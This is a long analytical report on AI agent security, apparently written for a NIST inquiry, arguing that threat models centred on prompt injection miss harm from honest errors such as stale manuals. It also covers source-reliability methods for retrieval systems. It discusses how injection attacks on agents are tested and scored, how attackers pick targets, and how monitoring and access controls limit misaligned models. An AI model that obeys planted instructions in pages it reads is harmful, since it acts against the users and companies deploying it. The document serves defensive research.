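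The other comments make a new category seem unlikely. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review of the filings, found that commenters most often favored extending NIST's existing frameworks and broadly agreed that indirect prompt injection was the top threat. If NIST extends its security frameworks without widening their scope, honest errors will stay outside them. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, also report wide agreement that agents pose novel security threats and that established security practices need adapting.

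Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes accidents under mistakes, one of its four categories of risk from advanced AI, alongside misuse, misalignment and structural risks. However, the paper concerns harms large enough to significantly damage humanity, and its technical proposals address misuse and misalignment. Four hundred lost orders would be far below that threshold. Still, the monitoring and access control it proposes for misaligned models would also limit the damage from a misinformed agent.

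### What security tests leave out

Researchers typically test for injection by running an agent on the same tasks twice, first with ordinary documents and then with documents that contain an attack. Suppose the agent completes 90 of 100 tasks in the ordinary run. In the attacked run, it completes 80 and obeys the attacker in 5. They would report a 90% success rate, an 80% success rate under attack and a 5% attack success rate.

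If the researchers wrote the documents and the expected answers to match, none of these figures measures how the agent handles an honest error. The agent failed ten tasks in the ordinary run, but the scoring assumes that the documents are right. An agent that ran every command in every manual without checking could get full marks in that run. The Judgment Integrity condition in the previous section has the same gap.

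The experiments by Yang and colleagues and by Ouyang and colleagues measure reliance on wrong content, so the gap is in security testing, not in research as a whole. Security researchers could narrow it by adding a third run that uses real earlier versions of some documents, and counting harmful actions in all three runs. A company could then see whether a defence that lowers the attack success rate also reduces harmful actions caused by outdated manuals.

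### What incident records leave out

Incident records could correct a list of threats based on experts' fears, but only if the records include the cause of each incident. The OECD AI incident monitor's entry on the Amazon outages, *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon*, doesn't mention the outdated wiki. It attributes the outages to AI-assisted code changes and inadequate review of AI-generated code. Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

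The OECD labels this text as AI-generated and warns readers not to report it as the OECD's official view. If Amazon's account is correct, the entry is itself an honest error on a public website, and an agent compiling statistics on AI incidents could include it.

Correcting the text would solve only part of the problem. The entry has fields for the industry, the people affected, the type of harm, the business function and the AI system's task, but none for the content the system relied on. So a researcher couldn't filter the entries for outdated sources, even if the descriptions mentioned them. The monitor's entry on Alexey Grigorev's deleted course platform also leaves out the older file that misdirected the agent. Two entries are too few to describe the whole monitor, but both omit the detail needed to count these cases.

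According to ReversingLabs, OWASP collected records of 7,714 incidents for its 2026 list from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and used classifiers to sort the 6,639 that had enough detail. Votes by security practitioners counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one quarter.

The vote and the incident data disagreed most about misinformation. It ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data, and it rose from ninth to seventh overall. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. This contrast is the best evidence that security practitioners underrate harm without an attacker. But it doesn't show how much of that harm came from wrong sources, because OWASP's misinformation category also includes hallucinations such as invented court cases.

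OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect", meaning that teams defend against it so heavily that few successful attacks reach a public database. That may be right, but the low count could also mean that attackers rarely try or that victims don't notice. Only a count of attempts would distinguish between these explanations. Small honest errors often go unreported too.

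The security company Mend.io claims in its own *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that, according to the incident record, the most expensive failures have no attacker. The data don't support this, because OWASP counted incidents, and frequent incidents can still be cheap.

### The case for putting attackers first

An attacker chooses the target. Suppose an agent can run 1,000 commands, one of which destroys data worth $50,000, while the others do no harm. A mistake that selects a command at random costs $50 on average, while an attacker who can pick the destructive command costs $50,000 every time. Unlike an outdated page, an attacker can also wait for a night when nobody is watching, keep trying until a safeguard fails, and then use the same method on every company that runs the same agent.

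Defenders should therefore plan for the worst page an agent could read. If an engineer has limited the damage from anything an attacker might write, the same limit applies to anything a careless technician might write, so the engineer doesn't need to list all the ways people make mistakes.

Supporters of this view can add that honest error is an ordinary quality problem. Organisations already have editors and version control to deal with it, and better models should notice more of the remaining mistakes. But attackers improve along with the models. Anthropic told NIST that phishing and ransomware were still more profitable for most attackers than attacking agents, but that it expected more and better attacks as agents gained access to valuable data. A company that waited for attacks to appear in incident records would be preparing too late.

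### Losses over a million page reads

The point about targets concerns the cost of each incident, but total harm also depends on how often incidents happen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's agents read a million pages. One page in 100,000 is hostile, 5% of hostile pages succeed, and each success costs $50,000. One page in 200 is honestly wrong, the agents believe half of those pages, they act harmfully on 2% of the ones they believe, and each harmful action costs $500.

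| | Hostile pages | Honestly wrong pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pages read | 10 | 5,000 |
| Pages the agents believe | not needed | 2,500 |
| Harmful actions expected | 0.5 | 50 |
| Cost of each | $50,000 | $500 |
| Expected loss | $25,000 | $25,000 |

A threat model that covered only attacks would miss half of the expected loss. A count of incidents would overstate the share of the loss from honest errors, which cause a hundred times as many harmful actions as attacks do for the same total loss. A gap like OWASP's between votes and incidents could therefore appear even if practitioners judged the total losses correctly.

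Losses from attacks also vary more than losses from honest errors, even though the averages are equal. If harmful actions happen independently, the chance of no successful attack in a million reads is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. There is about a 9% chance of two or more successful attacks, which would cost at least $100,000. Honest errors have about the same chance of costing $30,000 or more. A small company that could absorb a $30,000 loss but not a $100,000 one would be right to worry more about attackers.

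However, honest errors may not be independent. If many companies use the same supplier and all their agents open the same stale guide on the same morning, that one page could cause hundreds of losses at once. The supplier would then face the sort of rare, large loss that people usually associate with attacks.

Each expected loss is a product, so doubling any input doubles the loss on that side. The inputs that could be wrong by the largest factor therefore matter most.

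| Input | Value in the example | What the evidence supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of pages that are hostile | 1 in 100,000 | Depends on which pages the agents open |
| Attacks that succeed | 5% | Measured in tests, with results from below 2% to over 50% depending on the defence |
| Cost of a successful attack | $50,000 | No typical figure |
| Share of pages that are wrong | 1 in 200 | Not established for agents in ordinary use |
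| Wrong pages the agents believe | 50% | Measured in tests, with averages of 41% to 83% for 14 models on plausible errors in search |
| Beliefs that lead to harmful action | 2% | Measured only when a user asks for an action |
| Cost of a harmful action | $500 | A few cases, from a refund to a deleted database |

Researchers know most about how often agents believe wrong content. Replacing the 50% rate with the lowest or highest average from Yang and colleagues would change the loss from honest errors to about $20,500 or $41,500. That loss would be $250,000 if one page in 20 were wrong and $2,500 if one in 2,000 were. The loss from attacks is just as uncertain. It would be $10,000 at a 2% success rate and $250,000 at 50%.

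This evidence therefore doesn't show whether honest errors or attacks do more harm. Even if attacks do more, the case that threat models undercount honest errors holds wherever those errors do enough harm to change what a company should do, which is true over much of this range.

The company also can't decide how to spend its budget from the totals alone. Suppose it could spend $5,000 on either a filter that prevents 80% of the attack losses or a review of old pages that prevents 10% of the losses from honest errors. The filter would save $20,000 and the review $2,500, so the company should buy the filter first. But it can't make that comparison if it has estimated only the attack losses.

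The example with 1,000 commands also understates the danger of honest errors. People write manuals about restarting, upgrading, deleting and paying because users need help with those. An error in a manual is therefore more likely than a random slip to involve a dangerous command.

### Does safety against attackers cover accidents?

This depends on what the attacker in the threat model can do. If an engineer has shown that no page the attacker could produce can cause a loss above some limit, that result also covers honest errors only if the attacker could produce every page that contains them.

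For prompt injection in the strict sense, A contains only pages with instructions that someone has planted for the model, so it excludes the stale guide. If the attacker can write anything at all, A includes a page identical to the stale guide, and a limit on the damage from that page also applies to the guide. OWASP's main recommendation in 2026 fits this broader case. It advises developers to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, said in OWASP's announcement (2026) that security should assume AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled". A developer who follows that advice is also largely prepared for honest errors, without having to count them.

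Threat models built around attackers can miss honest errors in trusted sources. These models usually name some sources that the attacker can't control, and defenders relax their checks on those. A company might let its agents run commands from a supplier's signed manual but not from a forum, even though the manual can also contain honest errors.

Some protections also fail because honest errors are so much more common than attacks. If a perfect detector sent every hostile page to an employee, who spent $20 worth of time on each, reviewing the ten hostile pages in the example would cost $200. If the detector also caught all 5,000 wrong pages, reviewing them would cost $100,000, four times the loss they would have caused. A company needs a cheaper way to handle common errors, or a way to review only those that could do serious damage.

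### Will better models fix it?

Better models will prevent some of these harms. In the study of vague financial questions, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the wrong kind of figure far less often than the other models. A model that notices a missing version number or looks for a newer page will avoid many mistakes. But if a clinic ended its Saturday hours in June and a page still lists them, no model can tell from that page alone. It would have to check another source or phone the clinic.

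Anthropic also expects companies to give more capable agents access to more sensitive data and permission for more consequential actions. In the example, if only 25% of wrong pages misled a new model but its wider permissions raised the share of harmful actions from 2% to 4%, the expected loss would still be $25,000. If each harmful action also cost more, the loss would rise.

Calling honest error a quality problem is reasonable as long as the quality team knows about it. The people who maintain a company's wiki may not know that an agent now follows their pages without a human reading them first. A security team could properly leave stale pages to the wiki's maintainers, but somebody has to tell the maintainers which pages an agent uses and what it can do based on them.

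### Older theories that cover both causes

NIST asked whether fields outside AI and cybersecurity had anything to offer. Engineers who study dependable systems already have a way to describe accidents and attacks together. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes a fault (a cause), an error (an incorrect part of the system's state) and a failure (a departure from correct service). This sense of "error" is narrower than the one in "honest error". In the maintenance guide example, the fault is the stale command, the error is the agent's assumption that `--clean` deletes only log files, and the failure is the loss of the orders.

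"Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing" classifies faults from eight viewpoints, including whether a fault arose inside or outside the system, whether people or nature caused it, whether it is permanent or temporary, and whether anyone meant harm. A stale command on a web page and a rival's edit to the same line are both external, made by people and permanent until someone corrects the page. They differ in whether the person acted deliberately and meant harm. An incident form based on this scheme would record both that difference and the agent's reliance on a bad page.

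The scheme also explains when one remedy can deal with both causes. An external fault does damage only if the system has a weakness that lets it through. Here, the weakness is that the agent runs a command without checking which version it applies to. Adding that check would stop both the stale command and a rival's edit that copied it word for word. But it wouldn't stop a rival who wrote a new destructive command and labelled it "version 5".

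*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) explains accidents in terms of control. A controller, whether a person or a program, chooses actions based on its picture of the process it is managing and updates that picture from feedback. Many accidents happen because the picture no longer matches the process. The agent's picture of the queue was one version out of date, so an action that was sensible for version 4 destroyed the orders in version 5. The explanation is the same whether the wrong picture came from a forgetful supplier or a malicious rival.

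Feedback also matters in Leveson's approach. After the restart, the agent learned that the queue was working normally again, which seemed to confirm that it had chosen the right command. It was not told how many orders were waiting, so it still did not know that orders had been lost. If the queue reported that number before and after every command, the agent could at least discover the loss.

Leveson also argues that investigators should ask why an action made sense to the person who took it, instead of stopping at human error. Amazon called the wiki incident a user error. An investigator following Leveson would still ask what the engineer could see when the tool gave its advice, and whether that included the age of the page.

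Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, makes a similar case for agents. He told ReversingLabs that the industry should stop adding approval steps and concentrate on detecting failures quickly and finding their causes. Leveson's theory supports his emphasis on feedback but not his dislike of barriers, because feedback that arrives after a deletion can't prevent it. The queue also needs an enforced rule that no restart may remove unprocessed orders. That rule would work against both the stale command and the rival's edit, but a determined attacker might also falsify the order count or disable the rule, so defenders would have to protect those too.

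## Can an agent weigh sources by their reliability?

An agent can weigh sources by their reliability, but current models make little use of a rating shown only as a label beside the text. Ratings help more when a program applies them before the model reads anything, or when developers have trained the model to use them. A source's reliability is the probability that its claims on a given kind of question are correct. A supplier's manuals might score 0.98 and a forum's posts 0.7. Even an accurate rating of the supplier wouldn't have saved the four hundred orders, because the outdated guide would have had the same high score as the pages around it.

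### Estimating sources and claims together

To find out which sources are reliable, an agent needs to know which of their claims are true, but it often needs reliable sources to find that out. Researchers who merge conflicting databases deal with this using a method called truth discovery. They guess either how reliable the sources are or which claims are true, use that guess to estimate the other, and repeat.

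Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, start with a Google search for the height of Mount Everest, which returned 29,035, 29,002 and 29,029 feet. The first figure was the most common, so a majority vote would choose it, but they give Wikipedia's 29,029 as the truth. (China and Nepal announced a new height of about 29,032 feet in 2020, so that answer is now outdated too.)

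Their main example has three sources that disagree about where six politicians were born.

| Politician | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland |
| Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai |
| Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
| Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya |
| Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York |

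Here is how the procedure would run.

1. Give all three sources the same weight and take a majority vote. This settles everyone except Gandhi, who has a three-way tie. It gets Obama wrong, because two sources list Kenya.
2. Score each source against the five settled answers. Source 1 matches two of them, for a score of 0.4. Sources 2 and 3 match four each, for 0.8.
3. Vote again using the scores, then rescore the sources, and repeat until nothing changes.

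Li and colleagues say truth discovery arrives at Hawaii, but the result depends on how it turns scores into weights. If each vote's weight equals its source's score, Kenya wins again by 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 to 0.8, and the procedure stops at the wrong answer.

### How much each source should count

For a yes-or-no claim, probability theory supplies the weight. Suppose the claim is as likely to be true as false before we look at any source, and the sources make their mistakes independently. A source with reliability r supports the claim with probability r if it is true and 1 − r if it is false. Its support therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by r/(1 − r), and its opposition divides them by the same amount. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so each source should get the weight

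log(r/(1 − r)).

With natural logarithms, a source with a reliability of 0.5 gets a weight of zero, one at 0.7 gets 0.85, one at 0.9 gets 2.20 and one at 0.99 gets 4.60. A source that is wrong more often than right gets a negative weight, so its support counts against a claim.

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) credits Nitzan and Paroush with showing in 1982 that no rule does better than weighting each source's vote by the log-odds that the source is right, provided the sources are independent and we know their reliabilities. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) sketches a proof. Suppose group A supports a claim and group B opposes it. Either everyone in A is right and everyone in B is wrong, or the reverse. The votes are the same in both cases, so any rule will be right in one and wrong in the other. The best rule therefore picks the more probable case,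 in which the group with the larger total of log-odds is right.

Suppose one source with a reliability of 0.9 supports a claim and two independent sources at 0.7 oppose it. The first source gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour, and the other two divide those odds by (7/3)² = 5.44. The result is 1.65 to 1, or a probability of 0.62, so the agent should side with the single source. If a third source at 0.7 also opposes the claim, the probability falls to 0.41 and the agent should switch. With only two opposing sources, adding up the raw reliabilities would have favoured them by 1.4 to 0.9 and would have been wrong 62% of the time.

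The same weights select Hawaii, the correct answer, if we treat Obama's birthplace as a choice between two places. Source 1, at 0.4, has a weight of −0.41, and the others have 1.39 each, so Hawaii wins by 1.39 to 0.98. Source 2 then matches all five settled answers, which breaks the tie over Gandhi's birthplace in favour of Porbandar, also the correct answer.

### Google's scores for web pages

In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google estimated the accuracy of web sources from 2.8 billion facts that programs had extracted from the web. Their method gives every source a default accuracy of 0.8, works out how probable each claimed fact is, and then resets each source's accuracy to the average probability of its facts. After several rounds, the researchers had scores for 119 million web pages.

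"Knowledge-Based Trust" separates the errors on a page from the errors of the programs reading it, which were far more common. In its example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two don't give it at all. Five programs, some of them inaccurate, read the eight pages and together produce 12 readings of "USA" and 12 of "Kenya". Someone who took every reading at face value would find a tie and blame good pages for the programs' mistakes. Anyone who rates sources by the answers an agent draws from them runs the same risk, because the agent may have misread a correct page.

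The accuracy scores had almost no relation to PageRank, Google's link-based measure of a page's importance. The researchers checked 100 websites with accuracy scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The fact that a site is well known is therefore weak evidence that it gets its facts right.

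Dong and colleagues also allow for questions with many possible wrong answers, which greatly changes the earlier example. Suppose there are ten equally likely wrong answers. If two sources at 0.7 agree on one answer and a source at 0.9 gives another, the 0.9 source is right only 14% of the time, because two independent sources rarely make the same mistake.

Honest sources often make the same mistake. If a clinic ended its Saturday hours in June, every page written before June lists the same old hours. An agent that expects wrong sources to disagree with each other would treat those matching pages as strong confirmation. For outdated content, an agent is safer treating the question as a choice between the old answer and the new one, and considering that the old pages may have copied one another.

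### Ranking pages by source

A RAG system can use reliability when it chooses which documents to show the model. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's similarity to the query by a number for its type of source:

score = similarity × source prior.

The priors are set by hand at 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government sources, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for organisations' reports, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for users' posts, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-written text. To fill a list of five, the system fetches the 15 most similar documents, applies the priors and keeps the best five.

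The researchers tried this with ten health questions and a collection of 120 documents, ten of which they had written to mislead. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose substantially, from 0.48 to 0.72, but a document counted as relevant if it matched the topic, whether or not it was correct. The share of misleading documents is more informative here, and it fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 16 documents to 14 across the ten questions. For two questions, the reranked list contained more misleading documents than before.

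This was a favourable test because every misleading document was labelled as AI-written or user-written. The stale maintenance guide would have counted as an organisation's report. With a similarity of 0.8, it would score 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.56. A forum post that correctly warned about `--clean` in version 5 could score at most 0.40, even if it matched the query perfectly. The reranking would have pushed the warning down and kept the guide at the top.

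### Labels in the model's input

Another option is to show the model every document and tell it how credible each one is. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) calls this credibility-aware generation. Each document gets a relevance level from 1 to 3, which drops as the document ages. Its final label is the lower of this level and its source's level, so only a relevant, recent document from a good source gets the top label.

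Pan and colleagues found that models of the time didn't use these labels well unless they had been trained to. The table shows scores from 0 to 1 for Mistral 7B models on two of the paper's tests. Some of the documents in the first test were outdated or off-topic, and at least half of those in the second were fake news articles.

| | Outdated or irrelevant documents | Fake news |
| --- | --- | --- |
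| Documents only | 0.598 | 0.204 |
| Documents after reranking | 0.741 | 0.373 |
| Documents with credibility labels | 0.679 | 0.315 |
| Labels, after training to use them | 0.835 | 0.613 |

Labels helped the untrained model less than reranking did. On fake news, they lowered the largest Llama 2 model's score from 0.430 to 0.279. Training made a big difference, but the labels were unusually dependable in the fake news test because every fake article had a low source rating and every real one had a high rating.

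These models are old, but newer ones seem to have the same weakness. In 2026 Yang and colleagues gave six models doctored search results that all supported a plausible wrong answer. They labeled the results and told the models to consider the labels when selecting information.

| Label on the doctored results | Adoption rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 75.4% |
| "Low" reliability | 70.3% |
| "High" reliability | 74.9% |
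| Reliability 0.10 | 71.5% |
| Reliability 0.50 | 71.8% |
| Reliability 0.95 | 73.7% |
| X | 71.1% |
| Reddit | 72.0% |
| Reuters | 72.2% |
| Wikipedia | 72.4% |

The "low" label reduced adoption in all six models, so they did take it into account, but the effect was far smaller than the label warranted. On a yes-or-no claim, a source with a reliability of 0.10 should count heavily against the answer it supports, yet the models still repeated that answer 71.5% of the time. Raising the stated reliability from 0.10 to 0.95 changed adoption by only about two points.

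The comparison with unlabelled results probably makes labels look slightly better than they are. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, dropped from 81.4% to 74.6% even when the label was "High". The instruction to consider labels may have made it more cautious regardless of the label. Excluding that model, "Low" lowers the average by 3.3 points and "High" raises it by 0.7.

However, the models often had no better source. If a question is about a recent event and every search result is marked unreliable, an agent may reasonably report the only answer it found, as long as it passes on the warning. Yang and colleagues also labelled only the doctored results in this test, so we can't tell whether a "Low" label would have made the models reject correct answers just as often.

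### Adjusting attention

If a model doesn't act on a reliability label, an engineer can build the rating into how the model processes text. Language models use a calculation called attention to set how much each earlier word affects the next one, and they run many of these calculations, called heads, in parallel. *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reduces the attention that certain heads give to documents with low credibility scores.

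To choose the heads, they gave a model questions along with a false article, adjusted one head at a time, and measured how far the probability of the wrong answer fell. They then adjusted only the heads with the largest effect. When they adjusted every head in Llama 3 8B instead, accuracy on a set of trivia questions fell from 64.4% to 51.5%.

The next table shows how the same model did on those questions with four good documents and one false article. It scored 64.3% without the false article.

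| | Perfect credibility scores | Scores from GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores not used | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| Scores in the prompt | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| Low-scoring documents removed | not tested | 57.7% |
| Attention adjusted | 64.4% | 62.2% |

Adjusting attention undid almost all the damage when the scores were perfect. With a model's own ratings, removing low-scoring documents worked nearly as well as adjusting attention, which did better by 1.4 to 4.5 points across three models and two sets of questions. Removal is much easier because it works with any model, while adjusting attention requires access to the model's internals. However, removal can discard the only page with the right answer.

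The adjustment also rescales the scores for each question so that the best document gets 1 and the worst gets 0. If four documents score 8 out of 10 and a fifth scores 7, the chosen attention heads ignore the fifth completely. That suits a test with one fake article among good ones, but it would be a bad way to treat a manual that is only slightly less reliable than the other documents.

### Voting by source

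*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a model answers the question once for each source, using only that source's documents. The system discards answers that the documents don't support, groups answers with the same meaning, and takes a weighted vote. It estimates the weights beforehand through truth discovery, by running a set of test questions against every source.

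One of their questions was when the eighth season of the TV series *Shameless* began. Two sources gave November 2018 and one gave November 2017. A majority vote picked 2018, but the system correctly chose 2017 because it had estimated the reliability of the first two sources at 0.26 and 0.32 and of the third at 0.89.

The system calculates each source's weight by multiplying its estimated reliability by the number of sources and subtracting one, instead of using log-odds. If one source at 0.9 disagrees with two at 0.7, the pair wins by 2.2 to 1.7. Siding with the pair is wrong for a yes-or-no claim, as the earlier calculation showed, but right for an open question where mistaken sources give different answers.

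Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of three real sources by having a model look up their claims on Google News.

| Source | Estimated reliability | Share of claims that were true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Politician A | 0.175 | 0.165 |
| Politician B | 0.539 | 0.606 |
| An account on X that posts breaking news | 0.660 | 0.738 |

The estimates are close and put the sources in the right order. But the politicians' claims came from PolitiFact, a fact-checking site that mostly checks claims somebody doubts. A politician who is right about 16.5% of disputed claims may be right about most other things, so an agent shouldn't use that figure to judge a claim about when a meeting starts. The estimates also depend on other sources having covered the same claims, which Hwang and colleagues say makes the method hard to apply to specialised topics. For example, few news sites write about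 the options of a queue's restart command.

### Who supplies the ratings?

An agent could rate sources itself, but this has worked less well than giving it accurate ratings. When Deng and colleagues adjusted attention using source scores, accuracy was 0.8 to 8.5 points lower with GPT-3.5's scores than with perfect ones. *ConflictScore* (2026), a method for measuring how models handle conflicting evidence, reports a small trial in which a model judged the trustworthiness of its documents before rewriting its answers. The model's score barely rose, from 85.03 to 85.19.

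Hwang and colleagues argue that rating a page by comparing it with what the model already knows defeats part of the purpose of looking it up. A model that did this would also favour outdated pages that match its own outdated knowledge.

In the label experiment, changing the name on a doctored result from Wikipedia to X lowered adoption by only 1.3 points on average. A person who distrusts X would probably react more strongly. However, the researchers had told the models to consider the labels, so the result doesn't show what models do when nobody mentions sources. In the main search test, the altered pages kept the domain names of real sites, and some of the models' trust may have come from those names.

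Ratings can also come from a formula. *ConflictRAG* (2026) calculates credibility from several measurements, gives more weight to those on which the sources differ most, and ranks each source by how close it comes to an ideal one. The paper reports that this beats hand-written rules by 7.1%. But a formula still needs measurements that track accuracy, and Google's results suggest that popularity doesn't.

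### Reliability on different subjects

A source is often more reliable on some topics than others, but most truth discovery methods assume that it is equally reliable on everything, according to Li and colleagues. A pharmacy's website, for example, may be excellent on opening hours but poor on drug interactions. Easy facts can also inflate a source's reliability score. Dong and colleagues mention a website about Hindi films that mostly supplied the fact that the films were in Hindi. Its accuracy on that fact is weak evidence that it gets release dates right.

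The natural fix is to score a source separately on each subject, but each score is then based on less evidence. Suppose an agent's developer has checked 100 claims from a site and found 90 correct. The standard error of that 90% is 3 percentage points. If the claims are split equally among 20 subjects, each subject has five, and the standard error for a subject with the same reliability is about 13 points. Some subjects will have all five claims correct, which would suggest a reliability of 1 and give the source infinite weight on those subjects.

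A developer can avoid this by starting every source with an imaginary record, such as seven correct claims out of ten. A source with five correct out of five then scores 12/15 = 0.80, and one with 90 out of 100 scores 97/110 = 0.88. The source with the longer record scores higher even though a smaller share of its checked claims were correct. The starting record is a guess, but it matters less as real checks accumulate.

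### A stale page from a good source

Source ratings help least with the error in the maintenance guide. If 20 of a supplier's 1,000 pages are wrong, a rating of 0.98 is accurate for the supplier overall but far too high for those 20. *ConflictRAG* gives the example of a search for the recommended vitamin D intake that returns a 2010 guideline of 400 units and a 2020 guideline of 600 to 800 units. If the same health authority had published both, its reputation couldn't help anyone choose between them.

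Rating pages by source and age together would help. Suppose a clinic's website is right about its hours 95% of the time when it posts them, and clinics change their hours every two years on average. As calculated earlier, hours posted three years ago have about a 22% chance of being unchanged. The page's reliability is then roughly 0.95 × 0.22 = 0.21. The log-odds weight of what it says about Saturday opening falls from 2.9 to −1.3, so the page becomes a reason to doubt the hours it lists.

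Pan and colleagues' labels are a rough version of this, since an old document can lose its high rating even if it comes from an excellent source. Their formula lowers the rating by one level each time the document's age passes another multiple of a threshold. With a threshold of one year, a three-year-old page about the clinic's hours would drop to the lowest level, which seems right. But a page of the same age about a building rule would drop just as far, so the threshold should depend on how fast the subject changes.

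Judging the maintenance guide by its age wouldn't have been enough, because it is still correct for version 4. The agent needs a reliability rating specific to the supplier's guides for the version in use, and it should rate a guide with no version number much lower.

### Outnumbered, new and minor sources

Because truth discovery usually starts with equal weights, it tends to favour the majority answer. Suppose a clinic updates the opening hours on its website while nine online directories keep the old ones. In the first round, the clinic's correct page is outvoted nine to one, and its score goes down. A source that is always first to report a change would lose points each time, so the method can penalise the source an agent should consult about recent changes.

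Starting from known facts reduces this problem. When Dong and colleagues set the initial scores using facts from an existing database, a measure of how well their method separated true claims from false ones rose from 0.439 to 0.693, where 1 is perfect. They seem to have used the same database to judge the results, so the true gain is probably smaller. A company could do something similar with facts it can confirm itself, such as which software versions it runs and what its suppliers charged last month.

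New and minor sources are at a disadvantage even when they're accurate. Google's method could extract only one fact each from more than a billion pages, far too few to rate any of those pages on its own. The researchers dealt with this by pooling pages from the same website, but that doesn't help a new website with only one page.

A low rating can also become permanent. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon let their system adjust its reliability prior for each type of source after each question, depending on whether the documents it had retrieved were relevant. Government sources rose from 0.90 to 0.995 over ten questions. Blogs stayed at 0.50 and user posts at 0.40, because none of them reached the top five and the system updated only the types it had retrieved. Under this rule, an accurate blog could stay at the bottom indefinitely. To prevent this, a developer could regularly check a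 random sample of low-ranked pages against confirmed facts and raise the rating of any source that does well.

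## Does a second source or a second agent help?

A second source or a second agent helps only as far as its mistakes differ from the first one's. If three websites list the same opening hours and two of them copied the third, an agent that reads all three has one piece of evidence. A reviewing agent adds just as little if it reads the same outdated manual as the acting agent.

Suppose three sources, each with a reliability of 0.7, oppose one at 0.9 on a yes-or-no claim. If the sources make their mistakes independently, the log-odds weights from the previous section give the lone source only a 0.41 probability of being right. But if the three copied a single page, they count as one source. The odds in favour of the lone source are then 9 ÷ (7/3) = 3.86 to 1, a probability of 0.79, and the agent should side with it instead. The four pages can look exactly the same in both cases, so the agent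 may not be able to tell from them whether the three are independent.

Many sources depend on one another only partly. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for this. If the sources' errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and every pair has a correlation of ρ, then k sources are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, three sources are worth 1.9 and ten are worth 2.7. Even a thousand would be worth no more than 3.3.

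### Copiers share mistakes

Two accurate sources agree most of the time even if neither copied the other, so agreement alone doesn't show copying. To detect copying, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, look for shared mistakes. A question usually has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so two independent sources rarely make the same mistake.

In their example, five sources list the employers of five computer scientists, and only one source gets all five right. Three of the others, two of which copied from the third, give the same wrong employer for each of three scientists, so a majority vote gets those three wrong. Ignoring the two copiers corrects two of these errors and leaves a three-way tie over the remaining scientist. Giving more weight to accurate sources then settles the tie correctly.

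In the paper's test on real data, the researchers assumed that each source is wrong 20% of the time, each question has 100 possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its entries. Under the paper's equations, each shared mistake then multiplies the odds of copying by about 400. Each shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.2, and each disagreement divides them by five.

The data came from 877 online bookshops that listed author names for 1,263 computer science books. The researchers checked the names for 100 of the books against their covers.

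| Method | Books with the right authors |
| --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 71% |
| Weighting shops by accuracy | 79% |
| Discounting copies | 83% |
| Both | 87% |

Weighting sources by accuracy can do worse than a plain majority vote if nobody checks for copying, as it did in a simulation where 80% of the sources were copiers. Copiers agree with one another, so a method that estimates accuracy from agreement overrates them.

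Outdated values make copying harder to detect. If a clinic changes its hours, every website that is wrong about them probably lists the old ones. Because there is only one likely wrong answer, a shared mistake multiplies the odds that the websites copied one another by about 4 instead of 400. Whether they copied or each checked with the clinic before the change matters little to the agent, because either way they all became wrong at the same time.

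The method also needs sources that cover many of the same questions. Of about 385,000 pairs of bookshops, only 2,916 had at least ten books in common. An agent with three web pages about one restart command has far less to compare, so it would have to look for other signs of copying, such as a credit line or identical wording.

### The Google update that never happened

Software can now write false reports as well as copy them, but such reports spread between websites long before language models. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second United Airlines bankruptcy.

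In 2025 Lily Ray, a specialist in search-engine optimisation, asked the AI search tool Perplexity for the latest news in her field. The answer said Google had just released a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update", but no such update existed. Ray writes in *The AI Slop Loop* (Search Engine Journal, 2026) that both pages Perplexity cited were AI-written posts on marketing agencies' blogs. Other websites carried the story too. When she wrote the article, ChatGPT and Google's AI search features still described the update as real.

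Ray's "working theory" is that the made-up detail started in one AI-written article, automated sites rewrote it, and more sites copied the rewrites. If so, an agent that found five articles about the update would have found the same mistake in all of them. The publishers were careless, but nothing in Ray's account suggests they meant to deceive anyone.

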